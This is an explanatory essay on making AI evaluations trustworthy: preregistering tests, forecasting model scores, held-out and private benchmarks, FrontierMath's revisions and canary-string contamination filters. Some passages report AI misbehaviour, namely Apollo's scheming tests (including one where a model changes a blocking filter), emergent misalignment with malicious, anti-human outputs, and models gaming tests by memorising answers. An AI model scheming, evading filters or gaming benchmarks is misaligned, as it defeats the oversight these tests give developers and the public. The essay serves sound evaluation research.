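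Drafting the report early is useful because it makes evaluators decide what they would write about a high score and a low one. But the definition includes no public registry or outside record of the date, so an institute could follow it entirely in private, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the plan had changed.

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of its own voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The international guide still linked to this draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. In November the agency opened a consultation on a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).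 "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Comments on that draft are due by 22 February.

### When a fixed test misses a dangerous ability

The main objection to preregistration in safety testing is that a fixed procedure can miss what a model can do. Suppose a company's plan allows one prompt, no tools and one attempt at each question. The model scores 30%, below the 50% that would trigger safeguards. A week later, a user gives it a search tool and ten attempts at each question, and it scores 70%. The company followed its plan and still gave the public false reassurance. Testers therefore need to be free to try ideas that nobody had when the company wrote the plan. A developer that wants to release its model might even prefer a rigid plan, because a weak test is more likely to give a low score.

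Capability elicitation is evaluators' term for this search for a model's best performance. The international network treats it as trial and error and recommends dividing the test questions into three sets. Evaluators use a handful of questions to become familiar with the model, typically 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. They also record every change they try, including those they abandon. A prompt that works only by luck on the tuning questions will probably do worse on the final ones, so evaluators can search freely without inflating the final score, though the split does not ensure that they search hard enough.

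One reply is to preregister the effort instead of the exact procedure. The plan could require two specialists to spend at least 200 hours on the model, with tools available and safeguards switched off, and to stop only after a set number of new ideas in a row had failed. That number needs to be large, because a short run of failures is weak evidence. If each new idea independently had a 5% chance of pushing the model over the threshold, ten failures in a row would still happen 60% of the time, and it would take 59 in a row to bring that below 5%. Real ideas are also not independent, since thirty versions of the same prompt may all fail for the same reason. A stopping rule can therefore support the claim that a team of a certain skill searched for a certain time and found nothing, but not the claim that the model is incapable.

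Blandfort and Pawar give a rough indication of how much a fixed procedure misses in practice, though the question remains open. They checked how much better their methods would have done if they had picked the best settings for each model and test after seeing the results. When models reported how they would behave, the correlation between those reports and their actual behaviour would have risen by 0.07 on average and by 0.28 in the most extreme case. The average loss is tolerable in a study of general tendencies, but someone looking for a dangerous ability has to worry about the extreme case. These figures concern self-prediction, so they don't measure how much a safety test would miss. They also cover only settings that the researchers had already tried, and a new tool or a cleverer prompt might make a larger difference.

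The other part of the reply is to label unplanned discoveries as exploratory. In psychology, readers who see that label are expected to wait for a second study before believing the result. Applying the same rule to safety tests would be a mistake. If a specialist gets a model to write a working exploit during unplanned probing, and a colleague confirms that it works, then the model has that ability even if the plan didn't cover the probing. The plan should state that any confirmed success counts towards the threshold, however the testers found it. They would need fresh tasks only to estimate how often the model succeeds.

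With that rule, the plan restricts claims that a model is safe but never delays a warning that it is dangerous. This removes much of the conflict between fixed plans and open-ended search. Someone must still decide how much search effort to require, and the developer should not decide that alone, because a shorter search makes a reassuring result more likely.

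## Predicting a model's results before the model exists

A registered plan proves little if its author could already have run the test. A medical trial has no results until researchers recruit and treat patients, but anyone can query a released language model for a few cents, as often as they like, before registering a plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet.

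### Registering for the next release

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol for preregistering a study before the language model it will use exists. The protocol is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of texts into categories. It aims to reduce p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

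The researcher uses current models to settle the prompts, settings and analysis, with as much trial and error as they like. They then register the whole procedure on a public site, along with a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, they run the procedure on it unchanged and report that result.

The rule for choosing models has to be precise enough for a third party to apply to any new release, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient one. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a company launches a new family. Their plan, registered on 25 March 2026, covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and excluded "mini" and special-purpose versions. Someone who registered on a random day between August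 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model.

### A test with nothing to find

Thomas and colleagues tried the protocol on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In the first, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. A hypothetical researcher wants to show that a treatment given between the two days reduced eating, but nobody had received a treatment, and the second day had fewer calories only about half the time. A false effect meant labelling at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picking the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

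They ran eleven configurations on 20 models. Some configurations changed the prompt, for instance by hinting that polished wording suggests AI, while others changed the randomness of the answers or put ten items in one prompt. For each false effect, they checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model released:

mitigation rate = false effects that disappear on the next model ÷ all false effects that could be checked on a next model

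If the next model gave no usable answers, they used the one after it. The rate was 17 out of 23 (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 out of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries.

Most of these comparisons used models that were already out, but Grok 4.20 came out six days after the registration, so that comparison was a real use of the protocol. Seven configurations had produced false effects on GPT 5.4, the model before Grok 4.20, one on the reviews and six on the diaries. Six of those seven effects disappeared on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.4 was not among the pilot models listed in their plan. Leaving it out would not have weakened their conclusion, because all five false effects on GPT 5.3 Chat, the model before GPT 5.4, also disappeared on Grok 4.20.

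The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that chose at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and would usually fall short on another try. In the published results, 24% of all usable diary runs reached 53%. Configurations that reached it on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other configuration. Only two of the 44 false effects reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Many of the others may have been noise, which a new set of diaries would also have exposed. The reviews are a more convincing example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of them as AI-written when it received ten at a time, and the next model labelled none.

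About a quarter of the false effects survived, so a result that passes the protocol can still be false. Sending ten reviews at a time had already produced false effects on the two models before Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, which different companies made. Running the protocol on a second new model would help, but probably by less than multiplying the two survival rates suggests, because effects that survive once may come from a weakness that many models share.

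A dishonest researcher could also choose the configuration most likely to survive. Thomas and colleagues tried picking the one with the largest false effect on the latest model, and the one that had worked on the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at or above 60%. It was at least 50% when they considered each company's models separately, though some of those samples were very small. Selective opening, where the researcher secretly registers several configurations and reveals only one that survives, would be more effective. With five configurations, each with an independent 27% chance of surviving, at least one would survive 79% of the time. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate plans or publishing every plan after a delay.

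Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still showed a false effect under at least one configuration. On Grok 4.20, two prompts that had not worked on GPT 5.4 each produced a rate of 58% in the diary task, so a researcher free to search would have found a false effect. The protocol also doesn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built one into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a second measurement.

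The protocol suits general claims about language models better than safety claims about a particular model, which have to be tested before its successor exists. Prompts tuned on older models may also fail to bring out a new model's full ability, so the new model could score low and still be unsafe.

### Developers who forecast their own models

A developer can make a forecast even earlier, before it has finished training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known example. OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training ended, and used only information available before it began. The method extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, using the formula

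−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model and k is 0.1. With a thousand times the computing power it falls to about 1, which means that the typical pass rate rises from about 14% to 37%.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. But OpenAI published a chart for only one group and named no outside registry, so readers have to take its word for when the predictions were made and for most of the results.

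It also left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that every smaller model solves at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no trend to extend. This seriously limits its use for safety, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that smaller models never show. Trends can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

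OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. It is unclear whether OpenAI registered any for its later models.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has preregistered forecasts of its models' loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) reports that one forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, using one three-hundredth of the computing power of the training run. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) repeats a post by Percy Liang, which says the team registered a loss of 2.252 for a larger model and then "beat it". The model did better than predicted, but the difference still counts as forecasting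 error.

Loss is easier to forecast than what a model can do. Marin notes that a small model's accuracy can stay near chance while the probability it gives to correct answers rises steadily. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiple-choice scores also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, so forecasters have to predict that as well as the probability of the right one. Forecasts' margins of error can also be too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (2026), standard 95% intervals covered only 61% of results for models larger than those used to fit the trend.

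Outsiders can make such forecasts without training a model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 public models and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on common benchmarks. They used these factors to predict results on harder tasks, such as acting as an agent. They registered their formulas and promised to keep checking them against future models, and they later did so with models including Llama 3.1 405B.

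### When an early-warning test gives no warning

Developers often test for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect a model to show before a dangerous one. Choosing a precursor is a prediction, but few people check whether it was right. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) does. Apollo tests models for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024, it designed tests of two supposed precursors, reasoning about oneself and reasoning about what others know. In one test, a model has to write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice and change the filter. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

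It later ran both sets of tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, and found that the precursors had low to medium predictive power. It looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm, meaning that no model scoring below the first threshold on the precursor tests scored above the second on the scheming tests. The pairs that rarely missed a model were often almost trivial, because they counted a miss only when the scheming score was very high. The easy versions of the precursor tests, which included hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were uninformative or misleading because they often depended on a single unusual insight. For example, even very capable models might score zero because they never checked whether something was altering their output.

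Apollo had used the precursor tests in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it now considers their reliability "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions. The later tests may be partly to blame, because they measure a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability. But Apollo knew all the results when it looked for patterns, and it expects that a real forecast would have done worse. It recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible. A developer that still relies on a precursor test could at least register the score it expects a model to reach before the dangerous ability appears, so that others can tell if the test failed to give warning.

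### Scoring a developer's understanding

A forecast of test results can also show how well a developer understands its model. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests that regulators could use such forecasts when deciding whether to approve a release. The developer submits a model and its test results. The regulator then builds a new set of tests of the same general kind, but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer in a monitored room where nobody can run the model. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test. If its predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

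The pass mark should account for easy guesses. If the model fails 90 of 100 tasks, a developer that predicts failure every time is right 90% of the time without understanding anything. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The control group could also predict failure every time, so the developer would have to beat it to show any insight.

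Chan also argues that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it. But if regulators penalise only underestimates, developers will learn to overestimate their models' abilities. Regulators could therefore also grade the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalise developers that consistently overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise would be worth the effort. A regulator could run the extra tests without asking for predictions, and if nobody can predict such results, scoring individual developers' predictions would reveal little. Researchers have begun to study how predictable the results are. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models can predict another model's score on a new benchmark from a written description alone. Even good predictions would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a developer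 who can predict the results of a regulator's tests might still not foresee what millions of users will try.

### Asking outsiders before publication

Researchers can use other people's forecasts to check whether a result is surprising. In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user also made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) collected reactions from people who said they had expected it. One commenter wrote that it seemed "fairly straightforward" that such training would have broader effects.

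Before publication, Evans's team gave researchers who did not know the findings a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's references to Hitler and its hostility to humans. Like the students in Fischhoff's experiments who were not told the ending, they judged the possibilities without knowing what had happened. Including other results also mattered, because asking about only one strange finding would have suggested that it was true.

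The survey is modest evidence. Evans called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours and did not say how many people had taken part. He added that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, treats the survey as a sign of an "alarming gap" in researchers' understanding of alignment, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this survey. Respondents rated surprise rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can score them as forecasters.

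The survey also cannot show that a particular critic is wrong about what they expected. The commenter accepted Evans's answer but said he disagreed with the researchers surveyed, and he may have expected the result. Another critic, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was still surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably. That prediction was correct but too vague to deserve much credit.

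A stronger survey would ask for a probability for each possible result and publish the number of respondents and all their answers. Before releasing the paper, the researchers could also post the list with a hash of the real results and invite anyone to answer. Public forecasting tournaments already collect predictions this way. A critic who later called the finding obvious could then point to their dated answer or explain why they hadn't given one.

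## Held-out test sets and how they wear out

A developer can honestly register a forecast of its model's score and still train the model on the test questions. To prevent this, evaluators use a held-out test set, questions they keep from the people who build or train the model. They also fix the questions, answers and scoring method before they see the model, so they can't choose questions they know it will pass or fail.

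### Who can see the questions

Anyone can read the questions in a public test set, and usually the answers. Outsiders can look for mistakes, but developers can train on the questions, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. Some organisers add canary strings, unique markers that help developers filter test files out of their training data.

In a semi-private set, the organisers publish neither the questions nor the answers, but some outsiders still receive the questions. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the organisers have to send the questions there to test them. The developers don't receive the answers, but the organisers have to trust them not to keep the questions and work the answers out.

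With a fully private set, the organisers run the model on machines they control, and the developer learns only the score. The developer has to hand over the model, which a company may refuse to do. Models that anyone can download are easier to test this way. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

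Even when the test questions are hidden, the way the test is run can affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model must explore without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same semi-private set: 62.7% when the testing software carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize published both, but an organiser who had fixed only the questions in advance could have chosen to report either one alone.

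### How reported scores give away the answers

Even if nobody leaks a question, every reported score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, some slightly more and some slightly less. The guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 100 sheets. The combined sheet would score about 64% on the test, though the guesser would still get only about 50% on new questions.

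Developers can unintentionally produce a milder form of the same effect by adjusting a model after each score and keeping the changes that improve it. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting because each attempt depends on earlier scores.

Two remedies from 2015 limit how much developers learn from each score. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, in which the organiser has a hidden set and the developer has a practice set of similar questions. For each submission, the organiser compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, the organiser reports only the practice score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more, the organiser reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The organiser also adds noise to the threshold. When the budget runs out, the organiser needs a new hidden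 set. A model that gets 62% on the practice set and 61% on the hidden set leaves the budget unchanged, while one that gets 80% and 61% reduces it by one. Developers can test many models on the same hidden set, provided they rarely overfit.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The organiser also rounds the scores so that entrants can't learn from tiny differences. If the random guesser's best score so far were 50% and the margin five points, only about 1% of random sheets would produce a new score. The guesser would learn almost nothing from the other 99%. However, a genuine improvement of two points would also go unreported.

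Both methods work best with large test sets. On a test of 41 problems, each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so noise large enough to hide one answer could also hide a real difference between models. Neither method helps if the developer has seen the questions.

### Picking the best of many variants

A company can also get an inflated score without learning anything from earlier results, simply by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score. Suppose it has 27 equally good variants, each of which would answer 50% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score is

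√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the highest of 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average. The company would publish a score of about 54.5% and appear 4.5 points ahead of an equally good rival that took the test once.

In practice, variants of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the advantage. If they share three-quarters of the variance in their errors, the advantage falls to about 2.2 points. Some variants may also really be better, and a company has good reason to release the best one. It should then test that variant on fresh questions and report the new score.

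*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies had been able to select variants this way on Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking. Users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns these votes into a score for each model. The site has no fixed set of questions to leak, but its scores still depend partly on which users happen to vote and what they ask.

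Some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the result they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March. They could not see these variants' scores, so they could not tell how much either company gained.

The researchers entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, to show that selection could matter. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as expected for identical models, but a company could still have published the higher score and hidden the lower one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The simulations are less helpful, because the paper describes a gain of about 100 points from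 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed that it had entered models in the Arena. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would do more to prevent selective reporting, because the best of three scores is still biased upwards.

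### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with original, unpublished problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

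Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that agreement.

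Epoch AI's own test of o3 in April 2025 gave a score of about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better testing software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, so this score doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the answers.

Epoch withholds some problems from OpenAI, which allows a partial check for memorisation. In July 2025 Epoch released Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. It made two public, gave OpenAI 28 with their solutions and withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and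 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had withheld. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This is only mildly reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference on the easier tiers runs from about −5 to 25 points, so OpenAI could still have had a sizeable advantage. OpenAI also had the questions for all the problems in those tiers, and the comparison cannot detect any benefit from practising on them.

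A model can also find a shortcut that the author of a secret question didn't know about. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had never seen the preprint. Epoch's rules allow models to look up mathematics papers.

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. That September it solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI). Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said Astra's solution was close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

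When Tier 4 came out fourteen months earlier, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch's website suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. A saturated test is worn out even if no question has leaked, because it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### Repairing a test or moving the goalposts

The June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all tiers, or 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and the rankings stayed similar.

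Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a technology consultancy, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%. The corrections probably don't explain the whole increase. A score of 35% is 17 out of 48 private problems. Even if the model had at first failed all 7 of the problems later removed and all 12 of those later corrected, then solved all 12 after correction, it would have reached only 29 out of 41, or 71%. Different settings or chance may also have contributed.

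A revision this large can decide whether a forecast comes true. Someone who predicted that no model would pass 60% on Tier 4 by a certain date could be right on the old version and wrong on the new one. Forecasters should therefore name the version they mean, and organisers should keep the old scores available.

Correcting a test question is legitimate if the question was wrong regardless of which model benefits, for example because a mathematician can prove that the listed answer is false. Reviewers should check every question, because if they check only those that a favoured model got wrong, the corrections can only raise its score. They should then rescore every model on the corrected test.

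Epoch AI came close to this standard in January 2026, when it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading software, so it regraded old answers. The other was in the wording, so it reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and only its models gained points, which might look suspicious. Epoch AI named those models in its dated changelog and explained the fault and the rule for choosing which models to rerun, so readers can judge the change for themselves.

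The record of the June revision is less detailed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned a month beforehand that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to henry, OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected, and Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for doubtful problems before mathematicians reviewed them. The models could have missed errors where they made the same mistake as the answer key, so this screening may have favoured their own answers. The human review reduces that risk, and the stable rankings suggest that the revision didn't strongly favour one company. But the changelog gives only the number of problems corrected and removed, and outsiders can't judge the corrections because the problems are secret.

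A better record would list, for each changed problem, the date and reason for the change, whether the question or the answer changed, and how each model's result changed. Epoch could do this without revealing the problems. It could also publish a hash of each version, so that if it ever releases the problems, readers can check that the problems match the ones it used.

The record should also include changes to the testing conditions. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models work with ten times as much text, because they were increasingly reaching the old limit. It reran only some recent, high-scoring models under the new limit, so comparing them with older models could exaggerate progress.

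### NIST's blind-data programme

In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing programme in which it acts as a neutral host. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations will submit datasets that nobody else can access, along with a task for AI models to perform. Developers will submit models for NIST to test on this data in an isolated environment, which should stop developers from training on the questions.

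NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests. One has 641 trials in which models interpret images of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures used in quantum computing research. Another has 10,000 trials in which models assess pictures of genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 in which they look for public safety events in images. NIST publishes the test plan and scoring metric for each, so outsiders can criticise the method even though they can't see the data.

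Participation is voluntary, but NIST posts the results of every system submitted and names the organisation that submitted it. If a company entered 27 variants, everyone could see all 27 results. The company could still advertise the best one, but readers could discount it accordingly.

The programme began with results from a single example model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on other data or tasks.

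### When nobody can check the questions

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested that about 5% of its problems needed correction, according to Digital Applied, far below the 42% that Epoch eventually found. More outside readers might have noticed the errors sooner, though publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that its errors will be caught quickly. Epoch didn't fix a misstated problem in its public sample until January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the question as written.

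Organisers can sometimes publish the questions and hide only the answers until a set date, as First Proof did. They can also use questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. Five models were tested on all 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four solved none. This approach needs answers that a computer can check, and someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly.

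Publishing the questions is much riskier when a test covers dangerous capabilities. A detailed question about fixing a failed step in making a pathogen, together with its answer, could serve as instructions. Even without the answers, a list of questions might show an attacker which steps experts consider hardest. The organisers may therefore have to keep the questions secret even after they stop using the test.

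Mistakes in such a test can also make a dangerous model look safe. Take the company that promised extra safeguards if its model got at least half of 100 laboratory questions right. Suppose the model knows 80 of the answers, but the answer key is wrong for 42 of the 100 questions. If the errors in the key are unrelated to what the model knows, it will score about 46%, and the company won't have to add the safeguards.

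Independent specialists could check a secret test without publishing it. They could report how many questions they reviewed, how often they disagreed with the answer key, and how the corrections changed each model's score. The organisers could publish a hash of the questions and answers before testing, so the specialists can confirm they are reviewing the version the model took. The developer shouldn't choose the specialists, because it would benefit if they overlooked errors that raise its model's score.

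## Canary strings and encrypted answer keys

Many authors publish their tests, ask developers not to train on them, and put a unique marker called a canary string in every file. A cooperative developer searches its training data for the string and drops any document that contains it. Anyone can ask the finished model for the string, and a model that gives it correctly has almost certainly been exposed to it.

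*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces canary strings to work by Carlini and others in 2018. They became popular after 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, whose organisers put a string in every task. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, many later tests used a longer string that contains BIG-bench's. A developer that filters out text containing the BIG-bench string therefore also removes those tests, even without knowing about them.

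Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, uses an established canary string. Some newer tests have their own, including *MedPhysBench* (2026), on medical physics calculations, and *AgentFairBench* (2026), on whether AI agents discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage. Developers can only filter for strings they know about, so a new string offers less protection at first.

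### What a recited string proves

Users have got GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to output BIG-bench's canary string, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. OpenAI independently discovered that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its published results.

For the other models, reciting the string is much weaker evidence of training on benchmark data, because the string also appears in blog posts and discussions about testing. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from the recited string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* concludes only that Google did not filter out the string aggressively enough. The evidence supports only the second conclusion. Anyone who tries this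 check also has to turn off web search, or the model may look the string up.

A model's failure to recite the string is weak evidence that it never trained on the test. Someone may have copied questions to another website without the string, so the developer's filter would keep the page and the model could learn the answers but not the string. A developer could also train a model not to repeat canary strings while leaving the test in its training data. The result can also depend on how the request is worded. GPT-4o mini usually gave BIG-bench's string when a user typed the benchmark's name correctly, but made one up when the name was in capitals. *AgentFairBench* describes its own string as "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

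If a canary string is too predictable, a model might also guess something close to it. *AgentFairBench* flags any output within about four character changes of its 28-character string. It puts the odds of the exact string appearing at a given point in random text at about 2 in 10^34. But 22 of the 28 characters are the test's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed this pattern and made up the other six characters would trigger the flag about 5% of the time. None of the 528 ordinary model outputs the researchers checked came close to the string, so the risk arises mainly when someone asks for it. Making the random part longer would remove this risk.

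*AgentFairBench* uses the same canary string in its public files and its private questions. If a model reproduces the string, the organisers can't tell whether it was exposed to the public files or the private questions. A separate string for the private questions would give a much clearer warning of a leak.

### How developers filter their training data

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model in 2025, describes three filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. The second splits each document into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and removes the document if more than 40% of its sequences match a test. The third removes documents that contain the canary strings of BIG-bench or the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, and sometimes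 removes associated documents too.

Anthropic reports that some test material remained in the training data anyway, including rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, official solutions and model-written answers. On one AIME question, the model's working led to the fraction 27,903/32,768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would be 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the original question, which suggests that it had memorised the answer. Anthropic recommends that authors add canary strings to their tests, and that people who use the tests add them to the models' responses.

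Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, refers back to this description. It reports a score of 99.79% on AIME 2025 and warns that contamination may have inflated it.

Outsiders can't tell why Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce BIG-bench's canary string if Anthropic filters for it. For example, a copy with a line break in the middle might have passed the filter.

Gemini's case is easier to explain because Google doesn't filter on canary strings, as Dave Orr of Google has confirmed, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Google instead looks for text that includes benchmark questions. The post argues that this is weaker because Google will miss any test it didn't think to exclude. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger because it also catches questions that have lost their canary string, but added that they would use both.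 Using both makes sense because each catches documents the other misses.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers searched the training data for passages from 208 tests. In the most contaminated part of the data, 0.026% of documents contained a match. The developers removed matches only for the 18 tests whose results they reported, so the models' scores on the other 190 may reflect some contamination. They also acknowledge that their search can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model's performance to GPT-4's level.

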